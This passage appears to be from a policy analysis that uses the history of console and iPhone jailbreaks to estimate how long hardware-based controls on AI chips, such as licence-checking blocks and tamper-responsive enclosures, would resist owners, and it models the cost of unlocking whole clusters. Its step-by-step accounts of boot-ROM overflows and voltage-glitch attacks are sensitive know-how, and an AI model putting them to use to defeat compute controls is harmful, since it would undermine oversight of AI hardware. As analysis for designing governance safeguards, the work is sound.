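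Sony responded by removing Linux from the console in an update on 1 April 2010. This blocked Hotz's attack but annoyed people who had bought the console partly for Linux. In December the group fail0verflow showed that Sony's reuse of a random number had exposed its signing keys, and cited the removal of Linux as its reason for attacking the console.

Hackers broke the Switch's security fastest. At a conference in December 2017, less than ten months after the launch, they described how they had used its graphics processor to write into the kernel's memory. Nintendo could fix that, but not the flaw that Kate Temkin and colleagues published on 23 April 2018, because it was in the boot ROM of the console's main chip, NVIDIA's Tegra X1.

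That boot ROM has a recovery mode in which it accepts files over USB and checks their signatures before running them. The flaw was in the code that handled a routine USB request for the device's status. The ROM copied as many bytes as the request specified, up to 65,535, into a much smaller space. The extra bytes overwrote the address to which the processor would return, so it jumped to the attacker's code before checking any signature. To enter recovery mode, the owner only had to connect two contacts beside the screen with a piece of wire.

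Nintendo had sold almost 15 million Switch consoles by the end of 2017. The chip's fuses could only be corrected at the factory, so only consoles made from about mid-2018 got the fix. These later Switches resisted the USB attack, but in 2020 Team Xecuter began selling implants that broke into them by glitching. How long one product resists attack is not a reliable measure of its design. The Tegra X1 had been on sale in another device since 2015, so its boot ROM lasted about three years in public, but barely one year after it began protecting a popular console.

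### PlayStation 5: a series of temporary breaks

The first hint of a PlayStation 5 break came in November 2021, a year after launch. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* quoted a report that fail0verflow claimed to have root keys that decrypt the console's firmware. The same weekend, a researcher known as TheFloW showed a hidden debugging menu on an ordinary console and said he did not plan to release his method. A picture of a menu is weak evidence, so the table uses the first exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) that others could run. It came out on 3 October 2022 and started from a flaw in the browser.

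This exploit worked only about a third of the time, and only on firmware 4.03 or earlier, which Sony had replaced about a year before, according to Engadget's *There’s an apparent PS5 jailbreak, but only for old firmware*. It could read and change the kernel's memory but could not run new code in the kernel, because the hypervisor still blocked it.

Newer exploits work on more recent firmware. In May 2025 hackers released Lapse, which uses a flaw present in PlayStation 5 firmware up to 10.01. On 29 September 2026 Nathan Fargo published Relapse, which covers versions 7.00 to 13.60. Sony had released version 13.60 only in July. Connor (2026) noted in *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* that Relapse also works on the PS5 Pro. In October a project called Byepervisor Reborn bypassed the hypervisor on 13.60 and earlier. Matteo (2026) explained in *Le jailbreak de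 la PS5 franchit un cap décisif avec un exploit* that the attack takes place as the console wakes from rest mode, when the hypervisor briefly loses control over memory addresses.

Sony closed both routes with versions 14.00 and 14.10. It released 14.10 on 1 October, and on 19 October a developer called Gezine posted a video showing the debugging menu on a console running that version. Antipov (2026) cautioned in *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель* that the menu does not prove a full break, that nobody has reproduced the result, and that the old method of bypassing the hypervisor no longer works.

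The gap between a firmware release and a public exploit for it has fallen from about a year in 2022 to under three months in 2026. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) raises the possibility that AI coding assistants explain the change but offers no evidence from the hackers. Another explanation is that more people are trying, which *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) attributes to Sony's announcement that it would stop making game discs for new titles by 2028.

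Nobody has shown a permanent break of the PlayStation 5 in the six years since its release. The boot ROM keys that leaked at the end of 2025 can be used to decrypt code but not to sign it. Owners who want an unlocked console have to keep it on old firmware and give up anything that requires a newer version.

### Switch 2: a jailbreak that stops short of the kernel

On 22 October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid, who calls himself pepsipu, released ns2jb, the first Switch 2 jailbreak, which he built with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reported that it starts from SmileBASIC 4, a programming app from Nintendo's shop, and lets the owner run home-made software and modify games. Switching the console off undoes the jailbreak.

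Ns2jb does not meet the measure used here, because it lacks kernel privileges and cannot reach the console's encryption keys, according to Ubergizmo's *Nintendo Switch 2 Jailbreak Progress Exposes Early Titles* (2026). Nintendo withdrew the app from sale and, 19 days after the release, shipped an update that reportedly fixed the flaw. Programs can still take over individual games but can no longer use them to reach the rest of the system.

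The case modestly supports the earlier inference that AI agents speed up the search for flaws. The support is limited because an experienced researcher directed the work.

### Twelve years for the Xbox One

The reset glitch worked on the Xbox 360 because an outsider could reach wires that controlled the main processor while it checked signatures. Microsoft learned from this when designing the Xbox One, which went on sale on 22 November 2013. Its designers treated the owner as the attacker and everything outside the main chip as untrusted, including the disk, the flash memory and the main memory. Tony Chen, a security engineer on the team, explained the approach in a 2019 talk.

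A small security processor inside the main chip starts first and checks every later stage. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes how its designers protected it:

- The boot ROM holds only about 19 kilobytes of code, which Microsoft reviewed heavily.
- The ROM checks two signatures, one RSA and one based on elliptic curves, on the next stage.
- A memory protection unit, a circuit that limits which memory each piece of code can use, separates outside data from the ROM's own.
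- Error-correcting codes detect changes to instructions as the processor fetches them.
- The ROM adds random delays.
- The usual debugging connections are off, so an attacker cannot watch the code run.

In early 2026 Markus Gaasedelen showed at the RE//verse conference how he had defeated this boot ROM with an attack he calls Bliss. He could not see inside the chip, so he worked out what it was doing by recording its power use, its reads from flash memory and the moments when it read its fuses. He used these signals to time his glitches, which let him target particular steps despite the random delays.

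Bliss briefly collapses the supply voltage twice during one start:

1. The first glitch makes the processor skip the loop that sets up the memory protection unit. From then on, the processor will treat any memory as code, including data from outside.
2. The ROM goes on to copy the header of the next bootloader from flash memory, where the owner can write anything. The second glitch hits the copying routine as it finishes, so that the processor takes its next address from the attacker's data.
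3. The processor jumps into the header that it has just copied and runs it as a program.

The glitch also corrupts saved settings that kept the ROM's copying code in a restricted mode, so the attacker's program gets full control of the security processor. This happens before the ROM checks any signature, so the two signature schemes, which protect well against a stolen key or a mathematical advance, made no difference. Repeating the signature check, the simplest defence against a glitch, would not have helped either.

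Each of the two glitches works about 1% of the time, so both work in the same start about once in 10,000 attempts. If each attempt took three seconds, as in the attack on AMD's server processors, the average wait would be about eight hours. Those rates apply only after tuning, and Gaasedelen ran automatic campaigns of about 100,000 to several million restarts to find the right moments and voltages.

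According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the Bliss attack can load unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft cannot repair the ROM in consoles it has sold.

But Bliss works only on the original 2013 model and not on the later One S or One X, Pure Xbox reported, and it needs several changes to the console's hardware. TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody will turn it into an implant that delivers the glitches automatically. Until then, it remains a laboratory result. The later models haven't been proven safe from glitching, since nobody has publicly shown an equal effort against them.

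The Xbox One's 12 years of resistance also depend on which exploits count. In July 2024 a hacker called carrot_c4k3 released an exploit for the kernel of the system that runs apps on both the Xbox One and the Xbox Series. Microsoft's hypervisor separates that system from the one that runs games, so the exploit gave no access to games or firmware. Counting it would cut the Xbox One's time to 10.7 years and the Xbox Series's to 3.7. In October 2026, Barr still wrote about a jailbreak of Microsoft's consoles as a future event.

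### iPhones: the operating system and the boot ROM

On phones, "jailbreak" usually means a break of the operating system. Hackers jailbroke the first iPhone within weeks of its launch on 29 June 2007, and found new jailbreaks for most versions of its operating system over the next decade. Apple fixed each with an update. Apple's servers also sign every installation, and each signature covers one particular phone and a fresh random number. The servers stop signing old versions soon after a new release, so an owner who has updated usually cannot go back.

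Such jailbreaks have become rarer. Apple released iOS 17 in September 2023, and by mid-2025 nobody had published a jailbreak for it on any phone with an A12 chip (2018) or later.

A boot ROM break lasts for the life of the phone. On 27 September 2019 a researcher called axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit that works on Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which covers every iPhone from the 4S of 2011 to the 8 and X of 2017. The boot ROM in these chips accepts files over USB when the phone is in a recovery mode. It sets aside memory for the incoming file and stores the address. If the computer interrupts the transfer at the right moment, the ROM frees the memory but keeps the address, and later writes the attacker's data there after the memory has been reused.

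The attacker needs a cable and has to repeat the process after each restart, but Apple can't stop the attack with an update. Axi0mX found the flaw by studying a 2018 Apple patch that fixed a USB error in a later, updatable boot stage. The same error was in the ROM, which Apple can't change.

One discovery thus produced very different lifetimes, depending on when Apple sold the chip:

| Chip and first iPhone | On sale | Public boot ROM break | Years |
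|---|---|---|---|
| A4, iPhone 4 | June 2010 | October 2010 | 0.3 |
| A5, iPhone 4S | October 2011 | September 2019 | 8.0 |
| A7, iPhone 5s | September 2013 | September 2019 | 6.0 |
| A9, iPhone 6s | September 2015 | September 2019 | 4.0 |
| A11, iPhone 8 | September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.0 |
| A12, iPhone XS | September 2018 | None by mid-2025 | More than 6.8 |

The A5 resisted attack for eight years and the A11 for two, but both had the same flaw, which Apple had carried from one generation to the next. An AI chip maker that reuses boot code, as it naturally would, takes the same risk, because attackers who begin with the old chip may already know the new one's flaw when it goes on sale.

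### The Secure Enclave

Since the A7, iPhones have had a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, with its own boot ROM. It holds a secret that is combined with the user's passcode to unlock the phone's data, and it limits how fast anyone can guess the passcode. Checkm8 takes over the main processor but not the Enclave, so someone who runs it on a stolen phone still can't read most of the owner's files.

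The Chinese team Pangu publicly broke the separation in less than a year. In July 2020 it showed a flaw in the Enclave's boot ROM on several of the same chips, which an attacker can exploit only after a break such as checkm8. As another safeguard, Apple added a separate circuit with the A13 that hashes the Enclave's software as it loads and mixes the result into some of the Enclave's keys, much as NVIDIA's H100 does with its attestation key.

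The Enclave's record supports putting a licence check on a separate processor such as the FSP, since an owner would then have to break two processors. But the Enclave only has to withhold a secret, without which the phone's files stay encrypted. A licence processor has to stop a chip that would otherwise run, which is harder.

### What buyers pay for an exploit

Companies that sell exploits to governments publish the prices they will pay for them, which are a rough measure of how hard the attacks are. Zerodium, an American broker, paid $1 million in 2015 for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely, and offered $2 million in January 2019 for one that needed no action by the user. Crowdfense, a competitor, offered $5 million to $7 million for such an attack in 2024. Apple, which pays researchers to report flaws, raised its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, or over $5 million with bonuses.

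These prices overstate what a chip's owner would have to pay, because they are for remote attacks on a stranger's phone, whereas an owner already has the device. In 2019, Zerodium offered $100,000 for a way past the lock screen of a phone in the attacker's hands, a twentieth of its top price. Sony's reward for a critical PlayStation 4 flaw started at $50,000 in 2020.

Exploit prices also depend on supply and demand, not just difficulty. In May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had too many. No public price list includes data-center GPU firmware, so nobody knows what a government that wanted thousands of chips unlocked would pay for such an exploit.

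### What the record leaves out

The five broken consoles in the first table lasted 0.8, 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 12.3 years, a median of 1.9. The first problem with this median is that it leaves out the Xbox Series and the Switch 2, which nobody has broken. They may last much longer, so omitting them biases the median downward. Statisticians call such observations censored, because the study ended before the event happened.

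The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, deals with this. At each break, it multiplies the estimated share of survivors by the fraction of devices still under observation that got through. Seven consoles were at risk when the Switch fell and six survived, so the share is 6/7. The Xbox 360 is next, with a fraction of 5/6. The Switch 2 then drops out of the count at 1.5 years, unbroken, which leaves four consoles when the PlayStation 5 falls and three when the PlayStation 3 does:

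6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.36

The estimated share of consoles not yet hacked falls below half only when the PlayStation 3 is hacked, so the median rises to 3.2 years. With only seven consoles, this figure is imprecise, and counting one of them differently would change it.

Secret breaks have the opposite effect, because the table dates only breaks that somebody chose to make public. Fail0verflow publicly ran Linux on the PlayStation 4 in 2015 but explained how it got into the kernel only much later. Delaying disclosure can also be part of a deal with the manufacturer. Parker (2026), in *PS5 Exploit So Bad That Hacker Was Afraid To Release It Patched*, described a hacker called Ark Sama who had hinted at a PlayStation 5 exploit for nearly a year. Ark Sama had reported it through Sony's reward programme and withheld the details until Sony fixed the flaw in October 2026.

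By contrast, Parreno (2026) reports in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* that a hacker called Jordy promised to publish after the programme declined to pay because somebody had already reported the same flaws.

Intelligence agencies and spyware makers have no reason to publish their attacks. In December 2023 the security company Kaspersky described spyware that used undocumented registers in Apple's chips to get around the kernel's memory protection. The method worked on chips from the A12 to the A16. The oldest traces of the campaign dated from 2019, so the attackers had been breaking into iPhones for about four years while hobbyists were finding them increasingly hard to jailbreak.

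The motive to attack also varies by device. The PlayStation 3 lasted over three years while Sony allowed Linux on it, and less than one more after Sony removed Linux. Since 2016, Microsoft has let any Xbox One owner pay a small fee to switch the console to a developer mode and run home-made programs. That removed a reason to attack the console, so lack of interest may explain part of the 12 years it resisted attack. Many Android phone makers let owners unlock the bootloader, so a phone's lock may stand simply because nobody needs to break it. A chip owner who lost millions of dollars' worth of computing to a compute rule would have no such permitted way around it.

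A demonstrated attack may still be too difficult for most owners to use. Barr points out that the vast majority of players have neither the time nor the patience to jailbreak a console. Anyone with a cable and a piece of wire could use the Switch's USB flaw, whereas Bliss needs a soldering iron, custom electronics and many restarts. Lack of time and patience is less of an obstacle for owners of AI chips, because one company may hold 10,000 identical chips and can pay staff to unlock them.

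### Against the working life of an AI chip

NVIDIA began shipping the H100 in late 2022 and Blackwell about two years later. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. We can reasonably assume that a chip helps train the most advanced models for three or four years and remains valuable for other work for two or three more.

Whether consoles resist attack for longer than the period when an AI chip matters most depends on whether the owner can refuse updates. An owner who can stay on old firmware benefits from any break, including those the manufacturer has since fixed. With fixed breaks included, the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives a 64% chance of a break within four years, which is inside that period.

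If short licences force every chip onto current firmware, only breaks that an update can't repair still count. Those came at 1.1 years for the Switch (boot ROM), 4.1 for the PlayStation 3 (keys), 5.8 for the Xbox 360 (reset glitch) and 12.3 for the Xbox One. The same method then gives an estimated 14% of devices broken within four years and 49% within six. On this record, forcing updates would add several years of resistance, though the estimate still rests on seven devices and on what hackers chose to publish.

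Neither figure is a forecast of how long a data-center GPU would resist attack. Hobbyists can afford to ruin several consoles at a few hundred dollars each, but an H100 costs tens of thousands, so fewer people will experiment on one. Those who do may have government funding, though. The rule's designers would also have to match the effort Microsoft put into the Xbox One, which it designed from the start to resist owners who tamper with the hardware.

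## What would it cost to unlock thousands of AI chips, and what raises that cost?

The dates for consoles and phones show how long it took somebody to break a lock once, usually on a single machine on a workbench. The largest AI models train on thousands of chips working together, so one unlocked H100 is of little use to an owner who wants to escape a compute rule. The owner has to unlock thousands and keep them running, perhaps without anyone noticing.

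### How an AI cluster differs from a games console

At around $30,000 a chip, ruining a hundred H100s in experiments costs $3 million, which a government could easily afford. Petrie designed the off-switch made of thousands of security blocks to withstand a secret project with a billion dollars and, if possible, a state that openly attacks the chips it holds. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state secretly cheating on a treaty could use hundreds of specialists, and that one openly breaking it could use thousands. A company hiding from its own country's regulator would have to rely on a few trusted employees, because any employee might report it. Larger groups do sometimes keep secrets, though, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the scheme to cheat emissions tests.

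Some attacks, such as a glitch at start-up, last only until the chip restarts. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly by hardware faults. A fault usually affects one server, so only a few chips have to restart. If the owner had to glitch those chips again each time, and this took 46.5 minutes, the average wait in the attack on AMD's Zen 3 processors, the waits would add up to 15 of the 54 days. An owner who kept some unlocked servers running as spares could swap one in and lose almost no time.

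Restarting the whole cluster takes longer, because training can't begin until the last chip has started. If *n* chips each wait a random time that averages *m*, the longest wait is about *m*(ln *n* + 0.58) on average. For 10,000 chips with an average wait of 46.5 minutes, that comes to 46.5 × 9.8 minutes, or 7.6 hours. An owner could tolerate that a few times a year.

An AI company that stays on old firmware to preserve an exploit also gradually loses access to new software, and probably to repairs. NVIDIA delivers a GPU's main firmware with its driver, and it releases bug fixes, speed improvements and support for new kinds of model through the same software. A state could hire programmers to maintain its own version of the driver, and a chip in its last years needs few updates anyway.

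A cluster is also much easier to find than a console. H100s draw up to 700 watts each, so 10,000 of them can draw seven megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. Ansari lists electricity metering and infrared images among the ways to spot large clusters. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

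### Does the lock have to be perfect?

The sceptical view is that a funded attacker will beat any lock that hobbyists can beat. Rohlf (2024) compares compute rules with the copy protection on films and games, and expects an adversary to invest far more in defeating the rules than anyone has spent on jailbreaking iPhones. Regulators should therefore assume that the adversary will find and exploit any flaw. Rohlf adds that the rules achieve nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip enforces them, because the adversary will otherwise get chips that don't.

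Ansari argues for a much weaker standard, in which the lock only has to make evasion cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance does. For states, Ansari thinks it is enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material.

Petrie and Aarne's project, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), relaxed its security standard within a year. Its founding memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the chip. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted a system that most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more than they gained by bypassing. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that raised the cost of cheating without perfect verification, but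 it is a poor example because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

Rohlf wants an attack to be extremely costly and its cost to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, but he does not require an unbreakable lock. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether designers can make attackers repeat expensive work on every chip.

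### A simple cost model

The cost of unlocking a group of chips can be written as

*C* = *F* + *n*(*c* + *qV*)

*F* is the attacker's one-time research cost, *n* is the number of chips, *c* is the cost of applying the attack to each chip, *q* is the fraction of chips the attack destroys, and *V* is the price of a replacement chip.

Nobody has published real values for AI chips, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the research costs $20 million and the owner has 10,000 chips. Each takes $500 of parts and labour, the attack ruins 2% of them, and a new chip costs $30,000. The expected loss from ruined chips is 2% of $30,000, or $600 a chip, so

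*C* = $20,000,000 + 10,000 × ($500 + $600) = $31,000,000

That is $3,100 a chip, about a tenth of its price. Unlocking the replacement chips would add about $0.2 million to the total. An owner with $300 million worth of chips that would otherwise sit idle would gladly pay this.

The formula leaves out time. If each chip takes a technician four hours, 10,000 chips take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people. The chips lose value during that time. More technicians would finish sooner, but a secret project would then have more people who might reveal it.

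### What a class-wide break does to the cost

A class-wide break, such as one that exploits a flaw in the firmware every chip runs, reduces *c* to almost nothing, because the owner's engineers write one program, copy it to all the chips, and seldom ruin any. The table gives the cost per chip for three kinds of attack, holding the research cost at $20 million and the chip price at $30,000.

| Attack | *c* | *q* | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
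|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw that every chip shares | $5 | 0 | $20,005 | $2,005 | $205 |
| Small hardware change to each chip | $500 | 2% | $21,100 | $3,100 | $1,300 |
| Long laboratory job on each chip | $20,000 | 20% | $46,000 | $28,000 | $26,200 |

For 1,000 chips, exploiting the software flaw costs nearly the same as making the small hardware change, because most of the cost is research. For 100,000 chips, the hardware change costs more than six times as much. It costs at least $1,100 a chip at any scale, while the cost per chip of exploiting the software flaw falls towards $5 as the number of chips grows. If somebody else publishes the exploit, the owner avoids the research cost.

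The laboratory attack costs almost as much as buying a new chip, which would strongly deter attackers if they had no cheaper method. But a chip whose circuits cost $26,000 to alter still costs $205 to unlock if its firmware has an exploitable flaw and the owner has 100,000 such chips. Money spent on physical protection is therefore largely wasted until the firmware is sound.

Ansari expects a state to seek an attack that is cheap per chip. The state could insert a backdoor while a company designs, manufactures or packages the chip, which would put the backdoor in the whole production run. That might cost far more than $20 million to arrange, but then almost nothing per chip.

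### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's security blocks are meant to raise *c*. Each block performs a small essential operation only while it has an allowance, which the regulator tops up by signing a licence for the block's latest random number, or nonce. An attacker has to get around thousands of these blocks on every chip.

The blocks take up little space. Petrie estimates that ten thousand of them would need up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The estimate is based on a published circuit that checks elliptic-curve signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, each block needs under 40,000 transistors.

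Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks, which steal secrets. Petrie's main design doesn't need the side-channel protection because its blocks hold only a public key, which isn't secret. Glitch detectors would still take space, but even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5% of the chip.

Petrie also tries to make each block hard to attack. The transistors that check the licence would sit right beside the ones that do the essential work, so cutting one would risk damaging the other. The blocks would check their licences at random times, so an attacker could not disturb them all with one pulse.

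An attacker could instead rewire the blocks with a focused ion beam. Petrie argues that the most common type, which uses gallium, can't resolve the features of chips made with the newest processes. jonathan h, who recruits for TamperSec, a start-up that builds enclosures for AI hardware, disagrees. He estimates that gallium beams can make edits as small as about 7 nanometres, while the smallest features on an H100 measure 9 to 12, and that helium beams can make finer edits at three to five times the cost. TamperSec has a commercial interest in such attacks being feasible, but relying on the attacker's tools being too coarse would be unwise.

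Requiring many edits per chip is a better defence. Suppose one edit takes an hour on a machine that rents for $200 an hour. If a chip had a single licence check, removing it would cost $200 plus the cost of opening the package, and ten machines could edit 10,000 chips in six weeks. Ansari's claim that editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for highly capable actors, would therefore not hold for chips with only one check. If the attacker instead had to disable 1,000 blocks at one edit each, each chip would need $200,000 of machine time, more than six times its price, and the 10,000 chips would take over 1,100 machine-years.

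Edits can also go wrong. Suppose the attacker defeats each block with probability 0.99 and a failed attempt ruins the chip. If the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 1,000 is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. The attacker would ruin some 23,000 chips, worth nearly $700 million, for each one unlocked.

This calculation assumes, among other things, that failure is permanent. If a failed glitch only leaves the block locked, the attacker can try again and defeat 1,000 blocks in about 1,010 attempts, without destroying thousands of chips.

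This defense also depends on the attacker having to defeat every block. Petrie reasons that if any part of the chip is broken, the whole computation will be faulty. However, chip makers already sell GPUs with defective cores switched off, and the rest of the chip works normally. Suppose the 1,000 blocks were spread over 100 cores, with ten blocks controlling each core. If the attacker has a 99% chance of defeating each block, the chance of defeating all ten on a core is 0.99^10, or about 90%. An attacker who could switch off the damaged cores would keep about 90 of the 100. To make a single failure disable the whole chip, designers would have to put blocks on paths that the whole chip shares. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path through the chip.

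### When one flaw opens every block

The riskiest assumption is that the blocks fail independently. If a manufacturer copies one design 10,000 times, any mistake in it appears in every copy. For example, chip makers build in test circuits that can read and set a chip's internal memory cells. If someone could use those circuits on a finished chip to write a large number into an allowance, the same method would work on every block.

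Let *s* be the chance that an attacker finds a flaw common to all the blocks. The chance of unlocking the chip is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.99^1000

With *s* at 5%, this is 5.004%. Nearly all the risk comes from the shared flaw, and adding another 9,000 blocks would make no noticeable difference.

A stolen authorization key has the same effect. The thief collects the nonces and signs a licence for each, and every block accepts its licence. Having more blocks doesn't help, because they are all working correctly. Splitting the key between several regulators reduces this risk.

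Petrie proposes putting several different block designs on each chip to guard against shared flaws. Some blocks would use other signature schemes or no cryptography. Others would have no random number generator, because outsiders would find it hard to check one. These last blocks would count used licences by permanently setting one bit for each. About 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years.

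If a chip had three designs, each with an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three would fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Real designs would not be fully independent, because they might share the circuit that counts down the allowance or the one that stops the essential operation. Petrie also suggests generating several physical layouts from one circuit description, but any error in the description's logic would appear in all of them.

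Using many blocks also creates a risk for honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one essential function. The manufacturer couldn't repair these chips with an update.

Backdoors inserted during manufacturing are also hard to detect. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. But according to a 2026 survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Some attacks change only the impurities that make silicon conduct, which ordinary photographs of the wiring would not show.

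### A guard processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which is meant to make tampering expensive by sealing an AI chip, all its memory and the guarantee processor inside one enclosure. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor is an "interlock" on the accelerator's only data path. It can then encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which would stop an owner from secretly linking chips into a larger cluster.

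The position of the interlock affects its cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work an H100 would have to do to encrypt each kind of traffic, as a share of its computing power:

- about 0.5% for the connection to the rest of the server
- about 3% for NVLink, the fast links between GPUs
- about 11% for the chip's own memory

Dedicated encryption circuits would do this work in practice, so the figures are a rough guide to their size and power use.

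Petrie and Aarne favour starting with the network card, because companies other than NVIDIA can make one and fit it to existing servers. But in NVIDIA's newest racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the network card, so the card would miss much of what the chips do together. It could read the GPUs' memory directly to fill the gap, though they warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings. NVIDIA has since built one of the features such a system would use. Its Vera Rubin rack encrypts traffic on every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. The encryption protects customers' data, and NVIDIA controls how it works, whereas flexHEG calls for an open design that several governments could inspect.

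The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident box can use seals, locks and cameras like the ones that guard nuclear material, and Petrie and Aarne think one could be ready within one to three years. A tamper-responsive box needs sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in its walls that changes electrically if somebody drills through it. It also needs a battery, because otherwise an attacker could cut the power before opening the box.

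When the sensors detect a break-in, wiping the secret keys is enough to stop the chip from signing false reports, but the box has to destroy the chip to stop the owner from using it at all. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: a capacitor that sends too much voltage through the circuits, thousands of one-time switches spread across the chip, and nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature. The capacitor would be the easiest to add to existing chips, while the switches have to be part of the chip's design.

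Another option is to derive a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. This needs no battery. The chip would use the key to decrypt its firmware, and could not run without that firmware. However, if a single employee of the manufacturer leaked the decrypted firmware, the owner could load it onto every opened chip. The attack would then be much cheaper per chip, because the same file would work on all of them.

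Heat makes it harder to seal a box around the chips. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the box needs openings for air or pipes for liquid, and an attacker can try to get in through them. A rack-sized box would be easier to build because it wouldn't have to fit tightly around each chip. But an attacker who opened one would reach 72 GPUs, so if breaking in took $36,000 of work, the cost per chip would be $500. Technicians also couldn't open a sealed rack to replace a failed part, so it would have to contain spares.

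### The record of sealed enclosures

Banks and governments have used tamper-responsive boxes for decades to protect cryptographic keys. The American standard for them, FIPS 140, has four security levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products at the highest level, made by IBM and Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, by exploiting its banking software, without opening the box.

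This record is better than any console's, but it is weak evidence about AI chips. These modules usually sit in guarded buildings whose owners want them to stay secure. Their makers publish little about the defences, and a state could have broken them in secret. The modules also produce far less heat than a GPU. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably get through the best current enclosures, but say it is hard to estimate the cost for each additional device, which is the number that matters most for a compute rule.

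Researchers have tested parts of a system for AI hardware, but not a complete one. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes a sensor that sends radio waves around the inside of a metal server case and raises an alarm when the pattern of reflections changes. Researchers tested it with an automatic rig that pushed needles into the case with high precision. A sequel, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adds a panel that can change how it reflects the waves. Petrie and Aarne point out that the prototype they cite was tested only with metal probes, and that an attacker might choose a material that disturbs radio waves less.

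*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a security conference talk, tested using explosives to destroy a chip when someone tampers with it. A licensed explosives contractor set off small commercial detonators, costing about $9 each, on or near NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The detonators pulverised the chip in two of six tests. In the other four, the chip came loose, survived intact, or showed no clear damage. Other explosives destroyed the chip in two further tests.

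The results don't support the talk's claim that the method is suitable for immediate deployment. The detonators worked only in certain positions, and the researchers set them off themselves instead of connecting them to a tamper sensor. Data centers would also need permits and trained staff. If one box in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a company with 10,000 GPUs would have ten small explosions a year.

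TamperSec is developing an enclosure that it says will prevent nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. This claim comes from Jonathan h's recruitment post, which gives no results from attempts to defeat the product. The 2024 flexHEG memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still treated a tamper-resistant module for AI models as something to develop, and described existing protections as not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries.

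### Years before protected chips replace the old ones

Even a successful enclosure would take years to matter, because owners can keep using chips without one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing frontier models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started now, in December 2026, the changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total and finish between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

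The second part of the estimate depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Petrie and Aarne use a figure from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's installed chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 each year. At that rate, the chips sold before the changeover would make up about 10% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If growth slows, they would remain important for longer.

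Ten percent is still a great deal of computing power. An owner who wanted to escape the rule could buy old chips second-hand, as Rohlf's argument predicts. Equipment that other companies can fit to existing servers would shorten the wait, and Petrie and Aarne think a well-funded project could deploy it in two to four years if the integration goes smoothly. However, an owner could disconnect this equipment more easily than circuits inside the chip.

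### Inspecting the chips

A regulator can also look for tampering that it failed to prevent. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, unlike on-chip meters and off-switches.

Inspectors can examine a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner has altered 500 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 60 chosen at random by serial number has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.95^60). If the owner altered only 100 chips, the inspector would need to examine about 300 to have the same chance. If the owner altered half of them, examining five would give a 97% chance.

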